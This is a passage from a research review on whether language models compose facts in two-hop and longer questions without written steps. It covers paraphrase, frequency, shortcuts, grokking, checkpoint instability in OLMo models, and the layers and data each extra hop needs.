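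To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When each person had only one biography, the classifier could hardly ever read the employer until just before the employer's name appeared, when it was almost always right. The model seemed to have learned the employer as the next item in a sequence, linked to the birthday and university before it. When each person had five varied, shuffled biographies, the classifiers could read all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared, so the model had linked the facts to the person's name.

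This is close to what Mehri and Schütze found in large models, where facts that a classifier could read from the model's activations at the name were easier for the model to combine with other facts. Varied wording in the training text may be one reason some natural facts are easier to read this way than others, though neither study tested this in a large model.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, explain mathematically why varied wording helps. In their simplified model, pretraining stores a fact under the phrases that express it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning then links the question format to those phrases. The model can answer questions about facts missing from the fine-tuning data, as long as fine-tuning covered enough of the phrases they were stored under.

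Suppose the language has *R* ways of expressing a relation, each common fact appears in *K* of them, and fine-tuning includes *n* questions. Under the right conditions, Xu and Chen prove that the error rate on other facts is at most

*R* × exp(−*nK*² / 2*R*²).

With 20 phrases and 1,000 questions, one wording per fact gives a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. With three wordings, the bound falls to about 0.03%. The exponent contains the square of *K*, the number of wordings, so tripling *K* has the same effect on the exponent as asking nine times as many questions. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because the proof depends on idealized assumptions about how the model represents words.

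Xu and Chen also trained GPT-2 on real facts about films and their directors. As the theory predicts, the model answered more questions about unseen films when the training text expressed each fact in more ways.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that giving only some people varied biographies improved the model's accuracy at extracting facts about the rest, who still had just one biography each. They compare the first group to celebrities. This helps explain how a large model can answer questions about people it has rarely read about. Karmim and colleagues found no similar effect for composition.

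### Does paraphrase lead to composition?

Karmim and colleagues' baseline is a direct test because it uses the format that worked so well for Allen-Zhu and Li. Each person had five varied, shuffled biographies, and the training text contained no combinations of facts. The model answered nearly all single-fact questions but almost no two-hop questions, so five paraphrases were enough for recall but not composition. Balesni and colleagues used 30 wordings of each fact about the fictional couples, and that was not enough for composition either.

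Both experiments varied the wording of the sentences or questions but still introduced the person by name. Venuto and Venuto's successful format instead moved the fact to the position where a second hop occurs. The number of wordings a model sees may therefore matter less than whether some of them put the fact where a two-hop question would need it.

Writers often vary their wording to avoid repeating names. Instead of "Nebraska's state flower is the goldenrod", someone might write "The flower of Warren Buffett's home state is the goldenrod". The second sentence is both a paraphrase and a worked combination, so varied wording and worked combinations partly overlap in natural text. A study that asked a language model to paraphrase ordinary documents freely could add combinations unintentionally, and any improvement in two-hop accuracy would be hard to attribute to wording alone.

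Studies of continued pretraining, in which researchers train a large pretrained model further on new documents, could help answer this question. *SPA* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 Wikipedia passages and the model's own rewrites of them. The model correctly answered 58.2% of questions about the passages with five rewrites per passage and 70.74% with 27.

These questions come from SQuAD, where each answer is a span of text from one passage, so the improvement is in recall, not composition. More rewrites also mean more text about each passage, so the comparison doesn't fully separate variety from repetition. To test composition, researchers could hold the amount of text fixed, vary the number of rewrites, remove any rewrite that doesn't state a bridge entity, and ask two-hop questions across passages.

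### Frequency and recall

Large models recall frequent facts better than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often a set of facts appeared in OLMo's training text and found that the model was more likely to recall the frequent ones. This relationship appeared early in pretraining and strengthened over time.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar relationship in Pythia-12B, another open model. When a question used an entity's standard name, the number of mentions under all its names predicted accuracy better than the number under the standard name alone. The model therefore seems to combine what it learns about an entity under different names. Models in most synthetic experiments don't need to do this, because each entity has one fixed symbol.

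Frequency may also change how a model stores a fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how close to linear OLMo's representation of a relation is, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. This correlated at 0.82 with how often the two entities appeared together in the training text, and less strongly with mentions of the first entity alone (0.66) or the second alone (0.59). The larger OLMo model needed far fewer joint mentions than the smaller one to reach a nearly linear representation, although the study compared only three models in all.

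Together with Mehri and Schütze's results, this suggests that frequency could help composition by making frequent pairs easier to read from the model's internal state, which may make those facts easier to use in a later step. But the two studies measured readability differently, and nobody has measured frequency, readability and two-hop accuracy for the same facts. Mehri and Schütze also found that readability still mattered after controlling for how often the names appeared, so name frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

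The small-model results suggest a limit to what repetition can do. Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer transformer computed the answer to a single-fact question by its fifth layer. A linear calculation could predict the final layer's state from the fifth layer's almost perfectly, which suggests that the upper layers only had to pass the answer on. The same calculation was much less accurate for two-hop questions, where the upper layers had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

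On this account, repeating an isolated fact further trains the upper layers to pass on its answer but doesn't train them to use it as a second hop. Mentioning a fact more often should therefore improve recall, and perhaps the first hop, but improve the second hop only if some of the added mentions combine it with another fact.

### Why two-hop accuracy and frequency are hard to connect

A correlation between frequency and two-hop accuracy would not be enough to show that frequency explains the differences, because frequent pairs of entities also provide shortcuts. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) examined 3,000 questions with two to four hops and counted how often the first entity appeared with the final answer in Wikipedia and in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Some pairs appeared together often.

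The problem affects well-known tests. Yang and colleagues checked a set of two-hop celebrity questions from Press and colleagues' work on the compositionality gap. For 85% of them, the first entity and the answer appeared together somewhere in Dolma. Yang and colleagues also made a version of their own test without the protections against shortcuts, and models scored about three times as high on it.

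Shortcuts are easier to measure when researchers write the training data themselves. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) used an artificial set of facts and found that, in 528 of 6,133 unseen two-hop questions, a single training fact also linked the first entity to the answer. Direct links of this kind could therefore account for an accuracy of at most about 9%.

Frequency may explain the large difference between countries and years in Yang and colleagues' results, but other causes are possible. Their final test set contains 6,975 questions with a year as the bridge and only 166 with a country, because the filter against shortcuts removed most of the country questions. Shortcuts are still unlikely to explain the high scores on countries. When the researchers also removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in a Google search, composability fell by only about 3%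 in relative terms among the models they could still measure.

The frequency of the bridge entity alone doesn't explain the difference between country and year questions well, since years also appear very often in ordinary text. The second-hop facts may differ more in frequency. The name of Cambodia's national anthem probably appears beside the word "Cambodia" fairly often in training text, but the fact that a particular writer won the Nobel Prize in 1946 may appear rarely. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that models may have learned facts about countries in combination more often. They did not compare country and year questions whose facts were equally frequent, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

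Their work on OLMo 7B comes closest to a direct test in a pretrained model. The training text is public, so they could search all of it and count how often each pair of entities appeared together. They found 110 suitable questions for which the model had learned both single facts at some point in training, and it answered 13 of them correctly at some point. They note that this is too few for a quantitative analysis, so the counts don't show whether frequency explains the difference. Greenblatt's easier questions, which used facts he expected to be more familiar, are also inconclusive, because only one of the two models did better on them.

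### An experiment on comparison

The best causal evidence about frequency comes from comparison tasks rather than composition. Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and invented exercises, such as sentences comparing the sizes of two countries. They could change how often each country appeared in both kinds of text.

When countries appeared with ordinary, uneven frequencies, the models learned in three stages. At first they tended to choose whichever country had appeared more often in training. Next they favored the country in a particular position in the question, such as the first one mentioned. They started to choose by size only later. When Chan and colleagues made all the countries about equally common, the first stage became much weaker and the models learned to choose by size sooner. Even late in training on uneven data, the models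 were more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent country.

The number of worked examples also mattered. Models never learned the comparison when the exercises made up 0.01% of the 1.1 billion training tokens. The correct method appeared after about 2,500 steps at 0.1%, and within the first 1,000 at 1%. This resembles the effect of φ on composition, but some of the improvement could be memorization, because the exercises had the same form as the test and covered the same countries.

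Chan and colleagues then looked for the three stages in OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text without added exercises. The stages appeared in the same order, although some models skipped some of them on some tasks. This is encouraging for small experiments, since a pattern found in a 163-million-parameter model also appeared in one about 200 times larger. However, it only shows that the order of the stages holds in larger models. Nobody retrained the large models with equal frequencies, so the causal effect of frequency has been shown only in small models.

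It may also not apply to composition, since a bias towards famous answers may slow comparison and composition by different amounts. Researchers could test this by replacing the comparison exercises with two-hop sentences, making the entities equally common in one training set but not in the other, and keeping the number of combinations per fact the same in both.

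## Does longer training improve composition in large models?

The evidence so far doesn't show that longer training improves composition in large models. If the small-model results held for large models, in-distribution composition would keep improving long after a model had memorized the facts, but few studies have tracked two-hop accuracy through the pretraining of a large model. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered few two-hop questions correctly at any point in training. In another, accuracy rose and fell sharply between neighboring checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

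### What counts as long training?

Wang and colleagues' small transformer needed about 50 times as many steps to compose facts as to fit its training data. Composing facts took more than 1,100 epochs, or passes through the data. With 313,600 training facts and 512 facts per step, one epoch took about 613 steps. Training for only 50 epochs would have ended after about 31,000 steps, about twice as many as the model took to fit the data.

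Large models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only about once, so their training is over a thousand times shorter than the small transformers' when measured in passes through the data. It is about as long when measured in steps. The last OLMo 7B checkpoint that Yang and colleagues examined came after 557,000 steps.

| | Small transformer when it fits the data | Small transformer when it composes almost perfectly | OLMo 7B at the last checkpoint |
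|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 14,000 | 700,000 | 557,000 |
| Passes through the data | 23 | 1,140 | About 1 |
| Times the model has seen an atomic fact on its own | 23 | 1,140 | Varies greatly between facts |

The number of passes can be misleading because ordinary text repeats popular facts in different documents, so the same pretraining run can be long for some facts and very short for others. A model that reads a large part of the web once may see that Paris is the capital of France many thousands of times, far more often than the small transformer saw any of its facts. It may see a fact about an obscure person only a few times.

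Repeating a fact in new documents is also different from repeating the same training set. The small transformer was trained repeatedly on combinations it had already memorized, so composing facts could hardly improve its accuracy on them. In Varma and colleagues' explanation, it switched to composing facts because this required smaller parameters. A model on its first pass through ordinary text keeps encountering new combinations, which it can predict better if it composes the facts. Single-pass training could therefore favor composition from the start.

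### Delayed gains in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization by comparing ten evenly spaced checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only some of them.

They counted a text as memorized once the model's average loss on it fell below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They chose the threshold for each subject so that 20–25% of the sampled texts qualified before the last checkpoint.

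This is a much weaker standard than in the small-model experiments. In a robustness check on chemistry texts, Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%, whereas Wang and colleagues' transformer got more than 99% of its training facts right. Li and colleagues also point out that a model can reach a low loss on a text before training on it. The model must then be predicting the text from what it learned elsewhere, which earlier studies might have called generalization. The delays Li and colleagues measured may therefore be delays between two kinds of generalization.

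Each checkpoint was lightly fine-tuned to follow instructions, then tested on math, coding, common sense and chemistry. Scores in each subject began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized enough text in that subject. Math and coding required much more memorized text than common sense and chemistry.

Li and colleagues then grouped the training texts by when the model memorized them, and the test questions by when it began to answer them consistently. They paired the text and question groups whose content was most similar. In the four math pairs they plotted, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the matching texts had leveled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later.

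The jumps are partly a result of how the questions were grouped. Each group contains only questions that the model began to answer consistently at the same checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to rise there. The analysis also leaves out questions that the model never learned, or learned and then forgot. The length of the delay is more informative, but similar content does not show that the training texts caused the later improvement.

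To see what was changing inside the model, the researchers listed the experts that handled most of each text in each layer, then counted the changes needed to turn one text's list into another's. After the model had memorized a group of texts, their lists became more alike even though the loss had stopped falling. The lists for math texts did not become steadily more like those for coding texts, so the change was specific to related material. By a second measure, the router's choices also became smoother from one layer to the next.

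Both measures followed benchmark accuracy closely. Across the four subjects, the difference between lists had a correlation with accuracy of −0.93 to −0.98, and smoothness had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99. Training loss was much less consistent, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.79. However, each figure comes from fewer than ten checkpoints, because the researchers excluded those from before accuracy began to rise. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

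None of these benchmarks isolates two-hop questions. A model may need only one fact to answer a chemistry question, and it can write out the steps of a math problem. The routing results also don't clearly match the small-model account. The lists became similar fastest in OLMoE's lower layers, while the late improvement in Wang and colleagues' transformer came mainly from the second hop in its upper layers. Li and colleagues' results make it plausible that a large model keeps improving after its loss on related text has leveled off, but they don't show that it gets better at composing facts.

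### Two-hop accuracy during pretraining

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, says that large language models often acquire this ability suddenly. The studies it cites include those by Wang, Ye, Abramov and their colleagues, whose evidence comes mainly from small transformers. To find out whether this is true of large models, researchers have to test the same model on two-hop questions at many training checkpoints.

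Yang and colleagues did this with 557 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, one for every 1,000 steps, and excluded every question whose first entity and answer had appeared together in a single training sequence. The model answered 13 of the remaining 110 questions correctly, 12 of them only after it had learned both single facts.

We would expect this order if the model was composing the facts, so the 12 cases are good evidence that ordinary pretraining can produce some latent composition. They are weaker evidence for the training-length prediction, because the order would be the same if the model could compose the facts as soon as it learned them. Yang and colleagues plot one case in detail but do not report the typical delay between learning the facts and composing them, or how often the model kept answering correctly afterwards. Even the full pretraining run did not produce latent composition on the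 other 97 questions.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked more recent OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters during pretraining. In one test, the prompt contains about 100 questions and answers about a historical figure's life, such as the name of his dog, without naming him. The model then has to answer further questions as that person. To name his doctor, it must work out who he is from the clues in the prompt and then recall a fact about him learned in pretraining, as in the second step of an ordinary two-hop question.

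When the person was Hitler, the 32-billion-parameter model named him correctly about 90% of the time from 2 trillion training tokens onwards, but its accuracy on the two-step questions still swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. The model could usually identify the bridge entity, but its ability to use it varied from checkpoint to checkpoint.

Wen and colleagues found similar swings in several other tests. In one, the answers to the example problems are 1, 2 and 3, and the model has to solve the next problem instead of continuing the pattern with 4. Accuracy was 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 82% at 2.21 trillion. Scores on common benchmarks stayed stable over the same period, so the model had not become worse in general. One further training step hardly changed its answers. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove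 them.

They propose that general methods compete with simpler ones for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which the model uses. This resembles Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, but the OLMo3 models repeatedly switched back to simpler methods, whereas the improvement in Wang and colleagues' small transformer lasted.

Because of these swings, comparing two checkpoints could show a large gain or a large loss depending on which two a researcher chose. A reliable test of the training-length prediction would need many checkpoints and a trend that is clear despite the swings.

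Later checkpoints can also be worse starting points for further training. Wen and colleagues chose one checkpoint that did well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same fine-tuning on math, the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint.

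The swings also affected how well models could use newly taught facts. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on the distances between an unnamed city and several real ones, then asked each one to name the city. Success varied between checkpoints. Experiments that teach invented facts to a single finished model, such as those of Balesni and colleagues and Feng and colleagues, might therefore have given somewhat different results with a slightly earlier checkpoint.

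It is also hard to tell when a model has learned the single facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 facts across 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, using six formats such as open questions and multiple choice. In 47.9% of the testable cases, a fact that the model could already give in one format was not available by the expected checkpoint in another format that the model had learned to handle.

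A two-hop question may need the fact in yet another form. If two-hop accuracy rises late, the model may have been slow to learn that form of the fact rather than slow to learn to compose. Elhelo and colleagues left multi-hop questions out of this part of their study because bridge entities would have complicated the tracking. But they found that the model's knowledge depended more on format as training went on, which suggests that longer training does not necessarily make a fact equally usable in every kind of question.

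### More training on the same facts

Another direct test would be to fine-tune a large pretrained model on combinations of facts for hundreds of epochs, much longer than in the fine-tuning experiments with invented facts. It would be better to use facts in which many combinations share the same second hop than to reuse the fictional couples, because composing the facts about the couples saves no storage.

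Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments suggest that such fine-tuning would have to be very long. In those experiments, a model pretrained only on correct math solutions learned to correct errors through fine-tuning only when the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. He therefore recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, well before the first trillion tokens. The evidence about error correction may not apply to facts, and he did not test the recommendation on his large models.

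Repeating the training data many times does not always help. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this for recall, using biographies with a single wording. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, found a similar failure in arithmetic. They trained several small transformers on addition and subtraction with the digits 0 to 9, leaving out the four problems that use both 5 and 7, such as 5 + 7 and 7 − 5. They then tested each model ten times on each of these four problems. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, was right all 40 times. The largest, with 10.6 million parameters, learned the training problems but failed all 40 attempts. It failed them all again after a run of 1.5 million steps, which is roughly 750,000 epochs if each step covered about half of the data, as the paper describes.

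The result shows that delayed generalization is not guaranteed, but it is weak evidence for any broader conclusion because it comes from one run with four test problems and the task does not involve chaining facts. The learning rate was also only 0.000001, a hundredth of the rate that Wang and colleagues used.

The learning rate matters because it affects the strength of weight decay, which is supposed to push a model from memorizing to generalizing. In the common form of weight decay, each step shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting, which was 0.1 in both studies. These fractions add up to 1,500,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.15 for Barron and White's run and 700,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 7 for Wang and colleagues'. Barron and White's run therefore had only about a fiftieth of the total weight decay, despite having about twice as many steps. If nothing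 else had changed the parameters, they would have kept about 86% of their size in Barron and White's run and less than 0.1% in Wang and colleagues'.

Their results also suggest that larger models generalize worse, because they have enough capacity to memorize everything. Wen and colleagues saw the opposite in language models, where the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 generalized more often than the 7-billion-parameter one.

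### What does a long-trained model gain?

Even when long training works, it may not give a model a general ability to compose. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* tested this with transformers whose layers share parameters, using a network of facts like Wang and colleagues'. One model slowly learned to compose isolated facts. It fit the training data by about 100,000 steps, and over the next 200,000 it began to find the right bridge entity for the out-of-distribution questions. It needed about a million steps in total to use those entities reliably.

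A second model, whose training data included combinations with the isolated facts in both positions, took less than a third as long. Both models were then trained on new facts, along with 8,000 of the old ones and their combinations to prevent forgetting. Neither could use the new facts as second hops, so the first model's longer training had given it no advantage.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* concludes that grokking gradually connects particular memorized facts to a method the model already uses for others. To use a new fact as a second hop, the models needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts. If large models learn the same way, a long pretraining run would help them compose the facts it repeats but would do little for facts added at the end. The paper cautions that its findings may not extend to standard transformers.

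For a third model, the isolated facts appeared in training combinations only as the second hop. Its accuracy on the test questions also rose long after it had fitted the training data, as in grokking. But the bridge entity did not appear in its middle layers when it answered, and it could not combine new facts with old ones. So if a large model's two-hop accuracy rose late in training, researchers would still need to test it on new facts to learn whether it had acquired a reusable method.

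### Why newer models do not settle the question

Two-hop scores have risen a great deal since GPT-4, but newer models differ in size, design, data and post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining), as well as in how long they were trained. Post-training could affect these scores even when a model has to answer immediately, for example by making it better at following the instruction to do so.

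A model that trains longer on new text also sees more facts, wordings and combinations. If it composes better, the cause could be the extra steps or the extra variety.

Researchers could separate these causes by training three copies of the same model. The first would train on a collection of text once, the second on the same collection twice, and the third once on a collection twice as large. The second and third runs would have the same number of steps, so a difference between them would show the effect of new text. A difference between the first and second would show the effect of repetition. The researchers would test all three copies on two-hop questions about facts that the first copy can already recall in several formats. Accuracy can change a lot between neighboring checkpoints, so they would need to average the results over many checkpoints near the end of each run.

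## Do more hops need more depth, size and data in large models too?

Large models get fewer questions right when chains are longer, as the small-model results predict. The evidence therefore supports the prediction that more hops need more depth, but no study has measured how many extra layers or training examples large models need for each hop. In the most direct test, pretraining did not reduce the number of examples GPT-2 needed, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Today's best models can follow some three-hop chains that hardly anyone would write down, which suggests that the small-model data requirement does not fully apply to them.

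### What each hop costs a small model

Yao and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers on invented people and their relationships. Their larger dataset has 500 people, with 100 on each of five levels. Each person has 20 relationships, such as "instructor" and "teacher", to people on the next level up. Every question starts from someone on the lowest level. A two-hop example is "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"

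Each training set contained all the single facts and a random sample of questions of one length. The researchers tested the model on other questions of that length, and repeated the training with more questions until the model answered over 80% of the test questions correctly.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
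| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The number of training questions rose tenfold with each hop, while the number of possible questions rose twentyfold because each hop adds a choice among 20 relationships. On the smaller dataset, which has 10 relationships per person, three hops took 5 times as many training questions as two, and four hops took 20 times as many as two.

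These factors are rough. Accuracy on four-hop questions was 6% with a million training questions and 100% with two million, and the researchers tested no amount in between. They also didn't test fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions. If fewer would have been enough, going from two hops to three increases the number of training questions needed by more than tenfold.

The ratio of inferred to atomic facts (φ) also had to rise with the length of the chain. There are 2,000 usable facts at each hop, so φ was 20,000/4,000 = 5 in the two-hop training set. With a million four-hop questions, φ was 1,000,000/8,000 = 125 and the model still failed, so a φ high enough for two hops may be far too low for four.

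The test was easier than a natural question in two ways. The models almost never had to chain relationships in a new order, because nearly every sequence, such as "the teacher of the instructor of", had appeared in training with other starting people, about 25 times on average for three hops. They also never had to use a fact at a new hop, because every question began on the lowest level.

### Why longer chains need so many examples

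A four-hop question requires more facts than a two-hop question and comes from a much larger set of possible combinations. To separate these two causes, Yao and colleagues limited the choice of relationships for the first two hops of the four-hop task. With only one allowed at each of those hops, there are 100 × 1 × 1 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 possible questions, as many as in the two-hop task. The model then learned the task from 20,000 training questions instead of two million. It needed rapidly more training questions as the researchers allowed more relationships, so they concluded that the amount of training data needed depends on the number of combinations rather than the number of facts in the chain.

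The experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes, though, because the chain may also have become shorter. If the first two relationships never change, each starting person always leads to the same person two levels up, so the model could memorize those 100 links and skip a hop.

Training on shorter chains first greatly reduced the amount of data needed. Yao and colleagues used curriculum learning, starting with two-hop questions, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones. The model then needed 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones, in total about a ninth of the two million questions it needed without the shorter ones. The number of questions needed still rose with each hop, since three hops took 40,000 with the same approach.

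Mixing the shorter questions in from the beginning helped much less. On the larger dataset, the model still failed with a million four-hop questions and succeeded with two million, just as it did when trained without shorter questions.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem mathematically in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. They considered a broad class of learning methods that stands in for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. If such a method sees only chains of *k* steps, the examples or computation it needs grow exponentially with *k*. They also prove that if the training data include shorter chains, a transformer can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with *k*. This holds whether the shorter chains are mixed in or presented first.

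This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' result for mixing, perhaps because the proof covers a simplified transformer and a task in which the prompt supplies half the links. The conflict matters for large models because ordinary pretraining is closer to mixing than to a curriculum. Web pages aren't sorted by difficulty, and they presumably contain many more short chains than long ones.

A model that learns to combine two facts does not necessarily learn to combine three. In Karmim and colleagues' experiments with synthetic biographies, the added text combined two facts at a time but never three. With the best format, accuracy was 76% on two-hop questions about the people in that text but 1% on three-hop questions about the same people. With a more modern model design based on Llama 3, the figures were 78% and 1%. These results fit the idea that models need separate examples for each number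 of hops. But the models may have memorized many of the two-hop answers, in which case they had no method to extend to a third hop.

Allen-Zhu notes that models trained on one-hop and three-hop examples, but no two-hop ones, may learn the three-hop task only after very long training and at unpredictable times.

### Does pretraining reduce the cost?

Pretraining on a large amount of text might teach a model a general way to compose facts, so that it needs fewer examples of each new kind of chain. Yao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning pretrained GPT-2 on their data about invented people.

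On the larger dataset, the pretrained model needed as many training questions as the model trained from scratch. Its three-hop accuracy was 4% with 100,000 questions and 88% with 200,000. Its four-hop accuracy was 25% with one million and 100% with two million. On the smaller dataset, it did worse than the model trained from scratch. It needed 10 times as many questions for three hops as for two, and 50 times as many for four, compared with 5 and 20 times for the model trained from scratch.

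This directly tests whether pretraining changes what additional hops require, but the evidence is limited. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and the two models encoded word positions differently, which may explain the worse results on the smaller dataset. More importantly, the pretrained GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters. It may never have learned to compose facts from ordinary text, in which case it had little to transfer to the new task.

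Results for current large models suggest that they need fewer training examples of each sequence of relationships than small models do. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 34% of Greenblatt's three-hop questions when given filler. Some of these questions go from a writer's age at death to a US state and then to that state's flower, a sequence that probably never appears in ordinary text. Yao and colleagues' models had about 25 examples of each three-hop sequence and would have failed with half as many. If Gemini had needed a similar number, it should have scored close to chance.

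Large models also improve more gradually than small ones. Yao and colleagues' models went from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy when the number of training questions doubled, while Gemini's scores on two and three hops fall in between. These averages could hide sharp jumps if the model had fully learned some combinations of facts and not others, but Greenblatt found both successes and failures among questions of the same form.

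The fall from two hops to four therefore matches the depth prediction only in direction. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to know how many chains of each length the training text contained, and that count is not available for any of these models. Repeating Yao and colleagues' fine-tuning with a current open model would be a more practical test. If the model learned the three-hop task from 20,000 or 40,000 questions instead of 200,000, that would show that pretraining on ordinary text can teach a reusable method.

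### How many layers does a chain need?

The other part of the depth prediction is that each additional hop needs more layers. Yao and colleagues tested this on their smaller dataset, using enough training questions for a 12-layer model to succeed at every number of hops.

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
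| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

To pass 90%, the models needed three layers for two hops, four for three and five for four. Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The shallower models also had fewer parameters, so their size could explain some of the difference.

They also prove a lower limit on depth. Suppose a transformer has *L* layers with *H* attention heads each (the parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens), and represents each token with *d* numbers of *p* bits. If it can answer *k*-hop questions for any set of relationships, then

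*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*).

The proof depends on word order. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relationships come before the name, so the model processes them before it reads where the chain starts. From the name onwards, information about the relationships can arrive only through the attention heads. The proof counts four tokens from the name to the end of the prompt, and together they can receive at most 4*LH* lists of *d* numbers, or 4*LHdp* bits.

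Those bits have to distinguish between all the chains the question could describe. Yao and colleagues construct a case with just two relationships in which sequences of *k* hops can produce at least 1.5^*k* different mappings from starting points to answers. Telling these mappings apart takes more than *k*/2 bits, so 4*LHdp* must be greater than *k*/2, which gives the formula.

The proof assumes that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on who the question is about. Yao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but don't know whether the result holds without it. The proof also covers only the hardest sets of relationships, since others may allow shortcuts, and it requires at least two more entities than hops.

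Even where these assumptions hold, the limit is far too low to explain failures on short chains. The small GPT-2 has 12 heads and 768 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, 8*pdH* is about 1.18 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than 1.18 million hops. Under the formula, the required depth eventually grows in proportion to the number of hops if the model gets no wider. The practical evidence that three or four hops need more layers comes from the table.

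If large models also needed only one extra layer per hop, depth would hardly limit them, since a typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, many more than a four-hop chain would need. But large models may use several layers for each hop, because they also have to interpret the wording and recognize names made up of several tokens. Having enough layers also doesn't help if the model has stored a fact in the wrong ones.

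### Can a model save layers by working in parallel?

Some chains need far fewer layers than they have steps. In Wang, Nichani and colleagues' task, the model alternates between links in the prompt and links stored in its parameters. In one of their examples, the prompt states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the model must recall that quarterbacks play football. They prove that a transformer can complete *k* rounds of this with log₂(*k*) + 1 layers when *k* is a power of two, so four layers are enough for eight rounds and five are enough for 16.

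The transformer does this by working on all parts of the chain at once. Its first layer completes every round separately, for every possible starting point. The second joins neighboring rounds into pairs, the third joins the pairs into groups of four, and so on. The prompt needs a token for every link it supplies, and the model must get wider as the number of entities and rounds grows. A short question about stored facts doesn't provide those tokens, so a model would have trouble using the same method. The proof is consistent with Yao and colleagues' limit, which allows a wider model to use fewer layers.

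Filler gives a model more tokens to work with in parallel, but no more layers. If the model finds the bridge entity in layer 20 at one token, later tokens can use it only from layer 21 onwards. A chain of dependent steps therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, however much filler there is.

The benefit of filler must therefore come from something other than extra depth. Filler may make each link between two facts more reliable. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy rose from 46% to 60%, a factor of 1.3. If each link became 1.3 times as reliable, three-hop accuracy should rise by a factor of about 1.7. It rose from 18% to 34%, a factor of 1.9. Four-hop accuracy stayed near chance even with filler, possibly because the model has too few usable layers.

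In principle, filler could also shorten the sequence of steps. While the model is still working out which state joined the union 37th, it could use the filler tokens to look up the flowers of several likely states, then pick the right one. This would resemble Wang, Nichani and colleagues' method, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether large models do this.

### Two hops within a prompt

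Allen-Zhu has made the largest controlled comparison between small synthetic tests and pretraining on real text. In Part 4.1 of his *Physics of Language Models* series, he designed a "synthetic playground" of five tasks for comparing model designs with little compute. In one task, Depo, the prompt contains links between symbols, and the model has to follow up to 8 or 16 of them without writing out intermediate steps. The training data include chains of every length up to the maximum, unlike the data in Yao and colleagues' main experiments.

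He built the playground because real pretraining at the scale most universities can afford reveals little about reasoning. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, did no better than guessing on two-hop questions. On standard benchmarks, changing the random starting point could shift a model's accuracy by 2–4 percentage points, which is more than many of the accuracy differences between designs.

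In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch to test whether the playground's results held at larger scale. The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and each was trained on one or two trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Some were transformers, and others were linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. The linear models came from three families: gated linear attention (GLA), Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2.

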